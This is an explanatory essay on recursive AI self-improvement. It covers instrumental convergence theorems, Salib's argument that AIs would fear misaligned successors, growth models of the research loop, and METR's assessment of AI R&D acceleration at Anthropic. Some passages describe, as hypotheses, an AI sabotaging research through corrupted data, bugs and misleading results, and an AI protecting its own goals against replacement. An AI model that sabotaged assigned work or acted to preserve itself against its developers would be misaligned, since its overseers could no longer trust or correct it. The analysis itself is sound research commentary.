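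Bostrom lists similar exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and an agent may prefer less knowledge if acquiring or storing it takes a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. A few goals directly conflict with improvement. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and one that aims to be as unintelligent as possible.

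Bostrom describes an agent with nearly unlimited goals that could become the first superintelligence and so shape the whole future to its liking. Such an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly, but it is a special case, as Bostrom says. An agent with an ordinary task and a deadline may well be sensible not to improve itself at all.

### What the theorems prove

Two groups of researchers have tried to express instrumental convergence mathematically. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions. An agent can act in each region, and its resources determine which actions it can take. It assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the feasible strategy that gives the highest sum.

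Their main theorem concerns a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose the agent can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and that those resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Then every optimal strategy involves acting in that region to gain resources. A further theorem extends this to a region the agent cares about slightly, as long as the gain elsewhere outweighs the most it could lose there.

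The proof is short. More resources only add to the agent's options, so they never hurt, and they help whenever the best plan needs them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial, but the theorems state precisely the conditions under which the argument holds.

Intelligence is harder to represent in this model than resources. The agent is outside the universe it acts on, so it can't rebuild itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest a workaround in which the agent can normally do something useful only once every hundred turns, but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. They call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". A more basic problem is that the agent always finds the best strategy, so it would gain nothing from better reasoning. Only an agent that can miss good plans has a reason to become a better planner.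 Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave such agents to future work, which they think might reveal incentives to acquire computing power and become more rational.

The theorems therefore support only the first of the three claims. The second and third are assumptions of the model, because an agent that always finds and follows the best strategy sees what is useful and does it.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) models agents in finite Markov decision processes, which are worlds with a finite list of states where the agent's actions affect which state comes next. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a score. The paper examines which actions are optimal under many different reward functions, and shows that in certain kinds of environment, optimal behaviour tends to keep the agent alive and its options open.

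An agent at a fork in the road can go left to one destination, or right to a junction from which it can reach any of three others. If each of the four destinations is equally likely to be the one the agent wants most, turning right is the best choice three times out of four. Self-improvement is like turning right if it lets the agent reach more outcomes.

An appendix to the paper shows that the result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues measure power roughly by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over possible reward functions. In a small example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is less likely to be optimal. Seeking power can be a detour, much as a broad education opens many careers but may not be the quickest way into any particular one.

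*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that the agent act optimally. Its results cover a wide range of decision procedures whose choices change when their target changes, including any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. This makes the theorems more relevant to real systems, which make mistakes. But the theorems still rely on counting possible goals, and the result depends on how much weight each goal gets.

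### Which goals to count

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are picked at random. Using standard decision theory, he finds that Sia tends to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires and choices that give her more options later. But he finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement. He concludes that if all we know is that her desires are random, we shouldn't give better than even odds that she will choose to enhance herself.

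Suppose Sia has a single choice between an outcome in which she becomes smarter and one in which she doesn't. If her desires about whole outcomes are random, she is equally likely to prefer either one, so intelligence has no special value to her unless it helps her get something else.

But that also weakens the example as a test of instrumental convergence, which is about getting into a better position for later choices. A choice between two final outcomes leaves out the reason for becoming smarter. When Gallow considers sequences of choices, he finds a bias towards keeping more choices open, which agrees in part with Turner and colleagues. This bias supports the case for self-improvement to the extent that greater ability opens up choices, but an untested redesign also leaves a lot to chance and may change the agent's desires. Gallow admits that he has no idea which of the biases would be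 strongest in a particular decision.

Gallow's way of picking random desires is also debatable. It makes how much Sia likes one possible world independent of how much she likes another. Most goals that anyone would give an AI aren't like that. A system that values a world with a million paper clips probably values a world with a million and one about as much, so it can use the same skills to bring about many of the worlds it likes. Gallow replies that he chose the most natural way of spreading probability over desires, and asks his critics which one they would use instead. That's a fair question, because "nearly any goal" has no definite meaning until someone says how to count goals, and training doesn't select goals at random.

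Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. On a probabilistic account, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, which depends on what the action is compared with. If the agent with the 100-hour task spends 60 hours doubling its speed, it gets closer to success than if it did nothing, but it finishes 10 hours later than if it had started the task right away. On a fit-based account, roughly, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely, and learning to make paper clips faster doesn't in itself produce any. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the dangerous kind of instrumental convergence.

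That conclusion is less of a problem here than it may be for arguments about catastrophe, because an agent deciding whether to improve itself can compare improvement with its actual alternatives, as in the break-even calculation, without a general theory of promotion. But his argument does rule out calling self-improvement useful without saying what it is better than.

### Why an AI might not want a successor

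An AI might have a strong reason to avoid self-improvement even if it would make the AI better at its task, because a redesign could change its goal. The theorems above assume that the agent's goal stays fixed while it gains power.

The law professor Peter Salib builds an argument on this possibility in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People worry that a more capable AI might pursue its own goals in ways that harm them, and Salib argues that an AI should worry about a more capable successor for the same reasons. If alignment (making an AI's goals match its maker's) is hard for people, he reasons, it should be hard for AIs too.

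Salib gives two reasons why an AI's ability to copy its own objective into a successor may not be an advantage. The first is that the objective may refer to the AI itself. If an AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes, a successor with a copy of that objective gets credit only for its own paper clips, and the two will compete for metal.

The second reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only coincided with its objective during training. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests, each of which used up one key. There were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all. An AI built to make paper clips might similarly learn to care about bending metal, and its successor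 might learn to care about casting it. The successor would make more paper clips, but it would not pursue the first AI's goal. To avoid this, the first AI would have to find its real goals among billions of learned numbers, which people can't do reliably either.

The Löbian obstacle from the previous section is a related formal problem. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) shows that self-modification doesn't misalign an agent that lacks information but otherwise chooses perfectly. If the agent optimises imperfectly, though, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. If each redesign had a 95% chance of preserving an agent's goals, they would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 redesigns.

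Salib predicts what AIs will do from the order in which they become able to improve AI, see the risk in doing so and align a successor. An AI that can improve itself but doesn't see the risk will go ahead. One that already knows how to align its successors can also go ahead, because it has nothing to fear. He argues that seeing the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so AIs will probably at some stage be able to improve themselves but think it too dangerous. He therefore expects progress to pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

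Salib's evidence for this order is that most people can understand the risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. He adds that GPT-4 could explain the risk but wasn't yet very good at machine learning research. But someone who can explain a danger may not act on it. Salib points out that people who can explain the risks of AI very well continue to build it. He attributes this partly to an arms race and thinks AIs might cooperate better than people, for example by showing one another their code.

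*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to the idea that a rational agent must protect its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to it, because by then it no longer has the goal. This may show that changing one's goals isn't irrational in itself. It does less to remove Salib's worry, since an AI deciding whether to build a successor still has its old goals. If it chooses by expected results, a successor that would work against those goals looks like a bad outcome. Gallow's finding that even random desires favour their own preservation also gives Salib's worry some support.

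An AI could fully accept Salib's account of the danger and still build a successor, because how much risk it should accept depends on its other options. Suppose an AI has a 60% chance of achieving its goal by itself, while a successor would have a 90% chance if it shared the goal and no chance if it didn't. Building the successor is worthwhile only if the chance that it shares the goal is above two-thirds. But if the first AI's own chance is only 9%, because it expects its developers to replace it soon, anything above a one-in-ten chance that the successor shares the goal is enough.

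An AI could also choose safer ways to get more done than building a new mind. It could run on faster chips, learn more about the world, write better software tools or train narrow systems for particular jobs. It could make temporary copies of itself, give each one a short task and delete them afterwards. To try a deeper change, it could test the changed version in isolation and keep a backup. None of these methods is completely safe, but most put its goals at much less risk than training a more capable successor from scratch.

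Salib discusses some of these methods, and argues that copies with self-referential goals would become competitors and that large groups often behave in ways none of their members intended. He accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement. But he says that getting it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that a very large increase in speed might change an AI's goals. These are good reasons for caution, but they aren't strong enough to rule out self-improvement in general. For example, a copy that exists for ten minutes to check a calculation has little opportunity to become a competitor, and an AI can write itself a better search tool without new hardware.

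What remains of Salib's argument is important because it gives an AI with lasting goals a reason to prefer modest, reversible improvements to radical ones, which are the most likely to produce very large gains. But any restraint would end once the AI learned to align successors with its own goals. That alignment wouldn't make the successors safe for people, since an AI devoted to making paper clips could then build a far more capable AI with the same goal.

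### Improving AI because someone asked

Salib's argument and the convergence thesis it opposes are both about agents that decide for themselves whether to improve. RSI doesn't require such an agent, because a person can tell an AI system to work on the next one.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch in the environment it had. His prompt gave no real detail on how to proceed, but the AI trained a small model without further help. When he asked it to improve that model, it tried out and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the AI that made it, which Conitzer attributes partly to the small scale of the training. Still, the AI carried out many of the steps needed to build an AI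 better than itself, because a user asked it to.

This does not show that the AI has a drive towards self-improvement, since it would presumably have written a tax calculator if Conitzer had asked for one. Similarly, the systems in the previous section edit their own code or train new versions of a model because people built them to. That explains their behaviour equally well whether or not they have any lasting goals.

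Salib excludes this case. In a footnote, he says that people might develop narrow systems with no awareness of their own situation and use them to improve AI. He calls this "a serious danger" but doesn't count it as self-improvement, because such a system isn't acting on goals of its own. It does count as RSI as the term is used here, since AI systems would be improving AI systems. Even if every AI were indifferent to its own improvement, people could still run the whole loop by giving instructions.

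RSI can proceed on instruction if AI systems do the work well enough when asked, but an AI's own motives could matter if they conflicted with its instructions. A system that feared its successor might refuse to help build it, or pretend to help while doing bad work. Salib imagines AIs slowing researchers down by corrupting their data, adding bugs to their code and producing misleading results. Developers would then have to detect the sabotage or train a more cooperative system.

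The benefits are also much larger for a developer than for an AI with a single task. If an AI has one hour of work, doubling its speed is worth at most half an hour of effort. If a developer's customers bring it 100 million such tasks, the same doubling is worth up to 50 million hours. The developer also has commercial and competitive reasons to want a better model. It can therefore have good reason to improve its AI even when the improvement wouldn't be worthwhile for any single task.

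## When the improvement loop would sustain itself

Whether the self-improvement loop speeds up depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each improvement is harder to find than the last. Economists modeled the second effect long before AI could do research, and most recent work on RSI adds the first effect to their model.

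### Research that gets harder

The model comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones on the growth of technology in whole economies. Applied to AI, it has two main quantities: algorithmic efficiency, A, and research effort, L, which to begin with is the number of human researchers. In the form that Ord gives, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which efficiency improves, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because of duplicated work and poor coordination. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how much harder ideas get to find as efficiency rises.

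Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as efficiency rises. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a team of 100 people is improving efficiency at 10% a year. By the time efficiency has doubled, the same team improves it at only 5% a year, and the laboratory needs 200 people to get back to 10%. A fixed team keeps making progress, but the laboratory must keep hiring to hold the growth rate steady. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors follow this pattern.

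### Adding AI researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, as well as people would, on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms halve the computation that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, or L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing hardware. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

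dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The proportional growth rate now varies with A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as efficiency rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows, and if the two are equal, efficiency grows exponentially.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of doublings in efficiency that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces. The loop accelerates if r is above 1. When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles too, and the larger workforce has to find the next doubling sooner than the smaller one found the last. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, which equals this ratio when β is 1.)

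For example, if the difficulty exponent is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results in months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.4 | 6 | 13.8 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 39 |
| Total for ten doublings | 35 | 60 | 182 |

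With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. In the idealised model, infinitely many doublings therefore take about 46 months in total, at which point efficiency becomes infinite. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last. Efficiency still rises a thousandfold, but this takes 15 years.

The value of r determines whether the loop speeds up, but not how quickly. In the first case, β is 1, so r can only be 1.2 if λ is also 1.2. Jones's λ is at most 1, though a higher value would make sense if efficiency gains made the AI researchers better as well as more numerous. If λ is 1 and β is about 0.83, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last and the series ends after 55 months.

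### The general condition

The same reasoning can apply when AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues state a more general condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed.

Their basic model of the loop has three. The first is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery, which covers whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The second is the effect of efficiency on AI capabilities, and the third is the effect of AI capabilities on the rate of discovery. The second and third form a chain, so their effects multiply, and the total then adds to the direct effect. Progress accelerates without more outside inputs if

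direct effect + (efficiency's effect on capability × capability's effect on discovery) > 1

The threshold is 1 because if efficiency is 1% higher and researchers also make improvements 1% faster, the proportional growth rate is unchanged. That rate rises only if the improvements come more than 1% faster.

Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.3%. Suppose it also raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. The total effect is 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1, which is above 1, so progress accelerates. If each 1% gain in capability raised the rate of discovery by only 0.3%, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow down. In the simpler model with only AI researchers, the direct effect is 1−β and the effect through capability is λ, so the condition again reduces to λ > β.

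Everything so far holds the supply of chips fixed, but better AI earns money that can pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a scenario in which chips that cost about $2 an hour to run do the work of a human knowledge worker, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. Cunningham and colleagues extend their condition to cover such loops, including one in which revenue pays for more training compute. Combined with the software loop, these loops could push the total above 1 even if the software loop alone fell short. Cunningham and colleagues leave them out of their calculations from data, partly because they expect large economic loops to be slower.

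### Estimates of the return to research

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if both triple every year, r is 1. Both rates are known only roughly.

Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a threefold gain each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found slower progress, at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. Research effort also grew, with staff at the leading companies increasing two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.

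These figures are consistent with an r below or above 1. If research effort triples every year, a 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency implies an r of 0.83, and a tenfold gain implies 2.1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), makes a similar comparison. Eth and Davidson measured software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and used the number of human researchers in each area as a proxy for research effort. They concluded that software probably improved faster than research effort grew, which puts r above 1.

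Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless cite this work, along with a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, as evidence that the condition for acceleration does not hold. Both statements can be true, because Erdil and colleagues, like Eth and Davidson, found that past progress alone doesn't make research easy enough for progress to accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers. An r above 1 implies acceleration only once AI does the research, because efficiency gains then add researchers.

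The number of researchers is also a flawed measure of research effort, because researchers have had more and more chips to work with. Suppose efficiency triples in a year when staff double and chips grow 3.3-fold. Then r is about 1.6 if effort is measured by staff alone, and about 0.9 if it is measured by chips alone. The right figure lies between the two and depends on how much each input contributes to research.

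The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a more pessimistic result. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog Noahpinion, they estimated an economic model of RSI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. Ideas also get harder to find in the example with r = 1.2, but the growing number of AI researchers more than makes up for it.

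### Whether experiments would hold up the research

In the simple model, a laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers has ten times the research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays fixed, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

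How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. At one extreme, every advance needs a fixed number of experiments, so adding 900 researchers would not speed up progress. At the other extreme, the extra researchers could get the same results from fewer or smaller experiments by planning them better, finding bugs before a run starts and learning more from each result. Economists call labour and compute complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

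Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) by using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. If laboratories can easily replace one with the other, they should shift towards whichever gets cheaper. The results were inconclusive. The data were poor, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether experiments need more compute as models get bigger. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can test a great many ideas if tests on small models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, but very few if each idea needs a test near full scale.

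Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, or with both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, compute isn't much of a bottleneck.

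Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found faster algorithmic progress for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some new algorithms help only at large scale. If so, a laboratory whose AI invents better algorithms might have to wait for more chips to benefit from them. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI with a fixed supply of compute could look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

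A shortage of data could also limit the loop, though Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why it may affect AI research less than other work. AI can train on its own answers in maths and coding because a program can check them, but much other work can't be checked this way. Progress in AI research could therefore be a poor guide to how broadly AI's capabilities are improving.

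Human judgement might also be in short supply. If AI can run experiments but can't tell which ones are worth running, the few people who can will limit how fast research goes. In the model, a shortage of any input means that capability adds less to discovery, and the total may fall below 1.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues used the available data for a rough test of whether the loop already sustains itself. They rearranged their condition into three factors, which together have to exceed 1:

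return to research × capability's effect on research effort × efficiency's effect on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They used the ECI to estimate how efficiency affects capability. Doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

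The only remaining unknown is then how much capability increases research effort, and the condition determines how large that effect would have to be. With r at 1, each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15% on the logarithmic scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, or about 17% with ordinary compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

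To estimate the actual figure, they started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and Joel Becker and colleagues had found a negative effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

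So the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet, but the 9% is uncertain, and it is an average over the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also applies to tasks that people do, and since research requires compute as well, total research effort probably grew less. But the gain per ECI point seems to be rising. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. The latest ECI point could therefore add more than the average one, perhaps enough to make up for the overestimate.

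The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and r is 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a 9% gain per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If r is 0.83, the threshold rises to about 18%. Whether a 9% gain is enough therefore depends on which estimate of past algorithmic progress is right.

Another method suggests that the loop is further from the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the effect of AI capability on research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how well better AI substitutes for more AI. In older data, that measure is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers to pass the 15% threshold. At 0.15, spending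 the entire budget on them would barely reach it.

No company publishes this share. It is probably still small, but it may be changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This method also shows that the loop can get stronger both because the models improve and because companies hand more of the research over to them.

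### Temporary acceleration

A laboratory could pass the threshold and later fall back below it, so that its growth speeds up only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will probably speed up some parts of model development much more than others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times more efficient reduces the total to 50.5. However much AI improves that process, the total stays above 50 units unless AI also improves the other one.

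The same thing happens if one part is close to a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs a model's calculations already uses the chips at 50% of their full speed, AI can at most double its speed. AI will probably help most with changes that take little compute to test, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new architectures, which need large training runs. A spurt driven by the first kind of change would end unless AI then became good at developing new architectures.

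The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly predicts that progress may accelerate for certain periods, but that the feedback loop "could easily peter out". Even a temporary spurt could matter a great deal. In the example with r = 1.2, the first five doublings take under two years and make AI research 32 times as efficient, and those gains would remain if the loop then weakened.

Spurts also make the loop hard to recognise from outside. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how returns will change later. An elasticity above 1 today is only weak evidence that acceleration will continue.

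### How quickly the loop could turn

In the model with r = 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after 46 months partly because the equation treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. In reality, a laboratory has to design a change, test it, train a model with it and deploy the model. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth to infinity is possible.

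If the generation time never falls below one week, there can be at most 53 generations in a year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so capability can't become infinite in any finite time, even if each generation is a million times better than the last.

Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many generations take a finite total time and their improvements add up to infinity. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no explosion in the mathematical sense. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and adding the same fixed amount of capability each time is enough.

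Ord finds it very unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some changes, such as rewriting an agent's instructions, take seconds, but they are a small part of what makes AI better at research. Better pretraining takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

He thinks AI could plausibly first accelerate progress by cutting the generation time from human speeds to machine speeds. Once the generation time can't fall any further, progress would continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, then eventually level off as AI approaches some limit. On this account, an intelligence explosion is quite possible in the loose sense but unlikely in the mathematical sense.

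The generation time also appears in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, which asks whether a small extra improvement grows or fades as it passes through successive rounds of development. The answer depends on a quantity like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. An extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

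If a is 3, σ is 2 and half of the potential benefit gets through, R is 0.75. If the laboratory then raises that share to 80% by removing review delays and no longer losing good ideas, R rises to 1.2 and the loop becomes self-amplifying, even though the AI is no more capable than before. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff or chips speed up progress without changing R. So fast progress doesn't prove that the loop is amplifying itself, and a loop that has just started to do so may look like ordinary progress.

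The generation time doesn't affect whether R exceeds 1, but it limits how fast gains can amplify. With R at 1.5 and two rounds of development a year, an extra gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many researchers the laboratory adds. R also falls as a line of research runs out of ideas, so the amplification ends unless somebody finds a new approach.

Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from one another. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.6 from its own work and gains another 0.5 from the other's, neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they reach 1.1. This is a reason to be careful with calculations based on a single company, such as the comparison of 15% with 9%.

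His simulations also show that a loop below the threshold can speed up progress substantially. Without any recursive feedback, his reference scenario takes 24 years to reach AGI and 96 years to reach superintelligence. With feedback that never brings R above 1, the times fall to about 21 and 74 years. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data, so these times aren't forecasts.

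### Three sceptics

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is a recursively self-improving system, so we already know how such systems behave. Scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, and they have better instruments and far more colleagues than they used to. Yet he judged that science advances at a roughly constant pace, because each discovery takes more effort than the last.

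The growth model already accounts for this objection through its difficulty exponent. Science has no fast way to turn discoveries into more scientists, but an algorithm that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher doubles the number a laboratory can run on the same chips. So the history of science is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but much weaker evidence about a loop in which ideas produce more researchers.

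In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad also argues from diminishing returns and bottlenecks. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in ability, such as in chess. If intelligence works like this, each new machine might be only a little better than the last despite an enormous increase in resources.

Whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But as Ord points out, the Elo scale is logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence.

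Advocates of an explosion can't strengthen their case just by choosing a more favourable scale for capability. Changing the scale changes how much efficiency affects capability, but it also changes how much capability affects research, and the product of the two effects stays the same. Thorstad's evidence would therefore be most relevant if it showed that gains in ability add little to research, which chess ratings can't show.

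In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He accepts that AI already makes researchers more productive and expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Naam's estimate is much more pessimistic than the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop falls short by less than a factor of two. Much of the difference could come from the assumed uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If we use these figures instead of the fourfold uplift, each ECI point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself. The respondents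 weren't necessarily AI researchers, so this doesn't confirm Naam's estimate, but it shows that ordinary disagreement about productivity is enough to produce it.

Naam also cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time, and fully autonomous research would require them to complete long chains of such tasks. This is a strong argument that full automation wasn't close, but the condition for acceleration can be met without it. An AI that needs help every quarter of an hour could still make its users much more productive, and the loop depends on how much that productivity rises with each new model.

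A laboratory could also try to make up for its models' weaknesses by running many of them. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that this wouldn't help enough, because parallel agents solve many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems improves less and less as their number grows. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar pattern, in which METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, whereas the returns to human labour fell much more slowly. The result comes from a single run of one task, but it counts against models in which twice as many AI researchers always do nearly twice as much research.

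The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees with Naam about where this leads. He argues that AI research is much like mathematics, because persistence and knowledge of many techniques can achieve a lot in both. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by September 2026 one had reportedly solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open math questions. Patel expects AI research to go through a similar change. One reason for doubt is that a computer can check a formal proof with little computation, whereas testing a new training method may require a long and expensive run. The comparison is more convincing for the parts of AI research that don't need such runs.

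Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Some sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, instead attribute it to Anthropic's spending on compute, which has grown even faster. If the sceptics are right, the acceleration depends on an outside input and isn't self-sustaining.

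## How much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

By October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and most of the acceleration probably came from its researchers' use of AI. That is the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment is the best evidence so far on how much AI is speeding up AI research inside a leading company, because METR saw data that outsiders normally can't. But the estimate is very uncertain, and readers can't check much of the evidence behind it.

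### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, the amount of code employees produced, and internal surveys. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

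METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where they depended on redacted material. It warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

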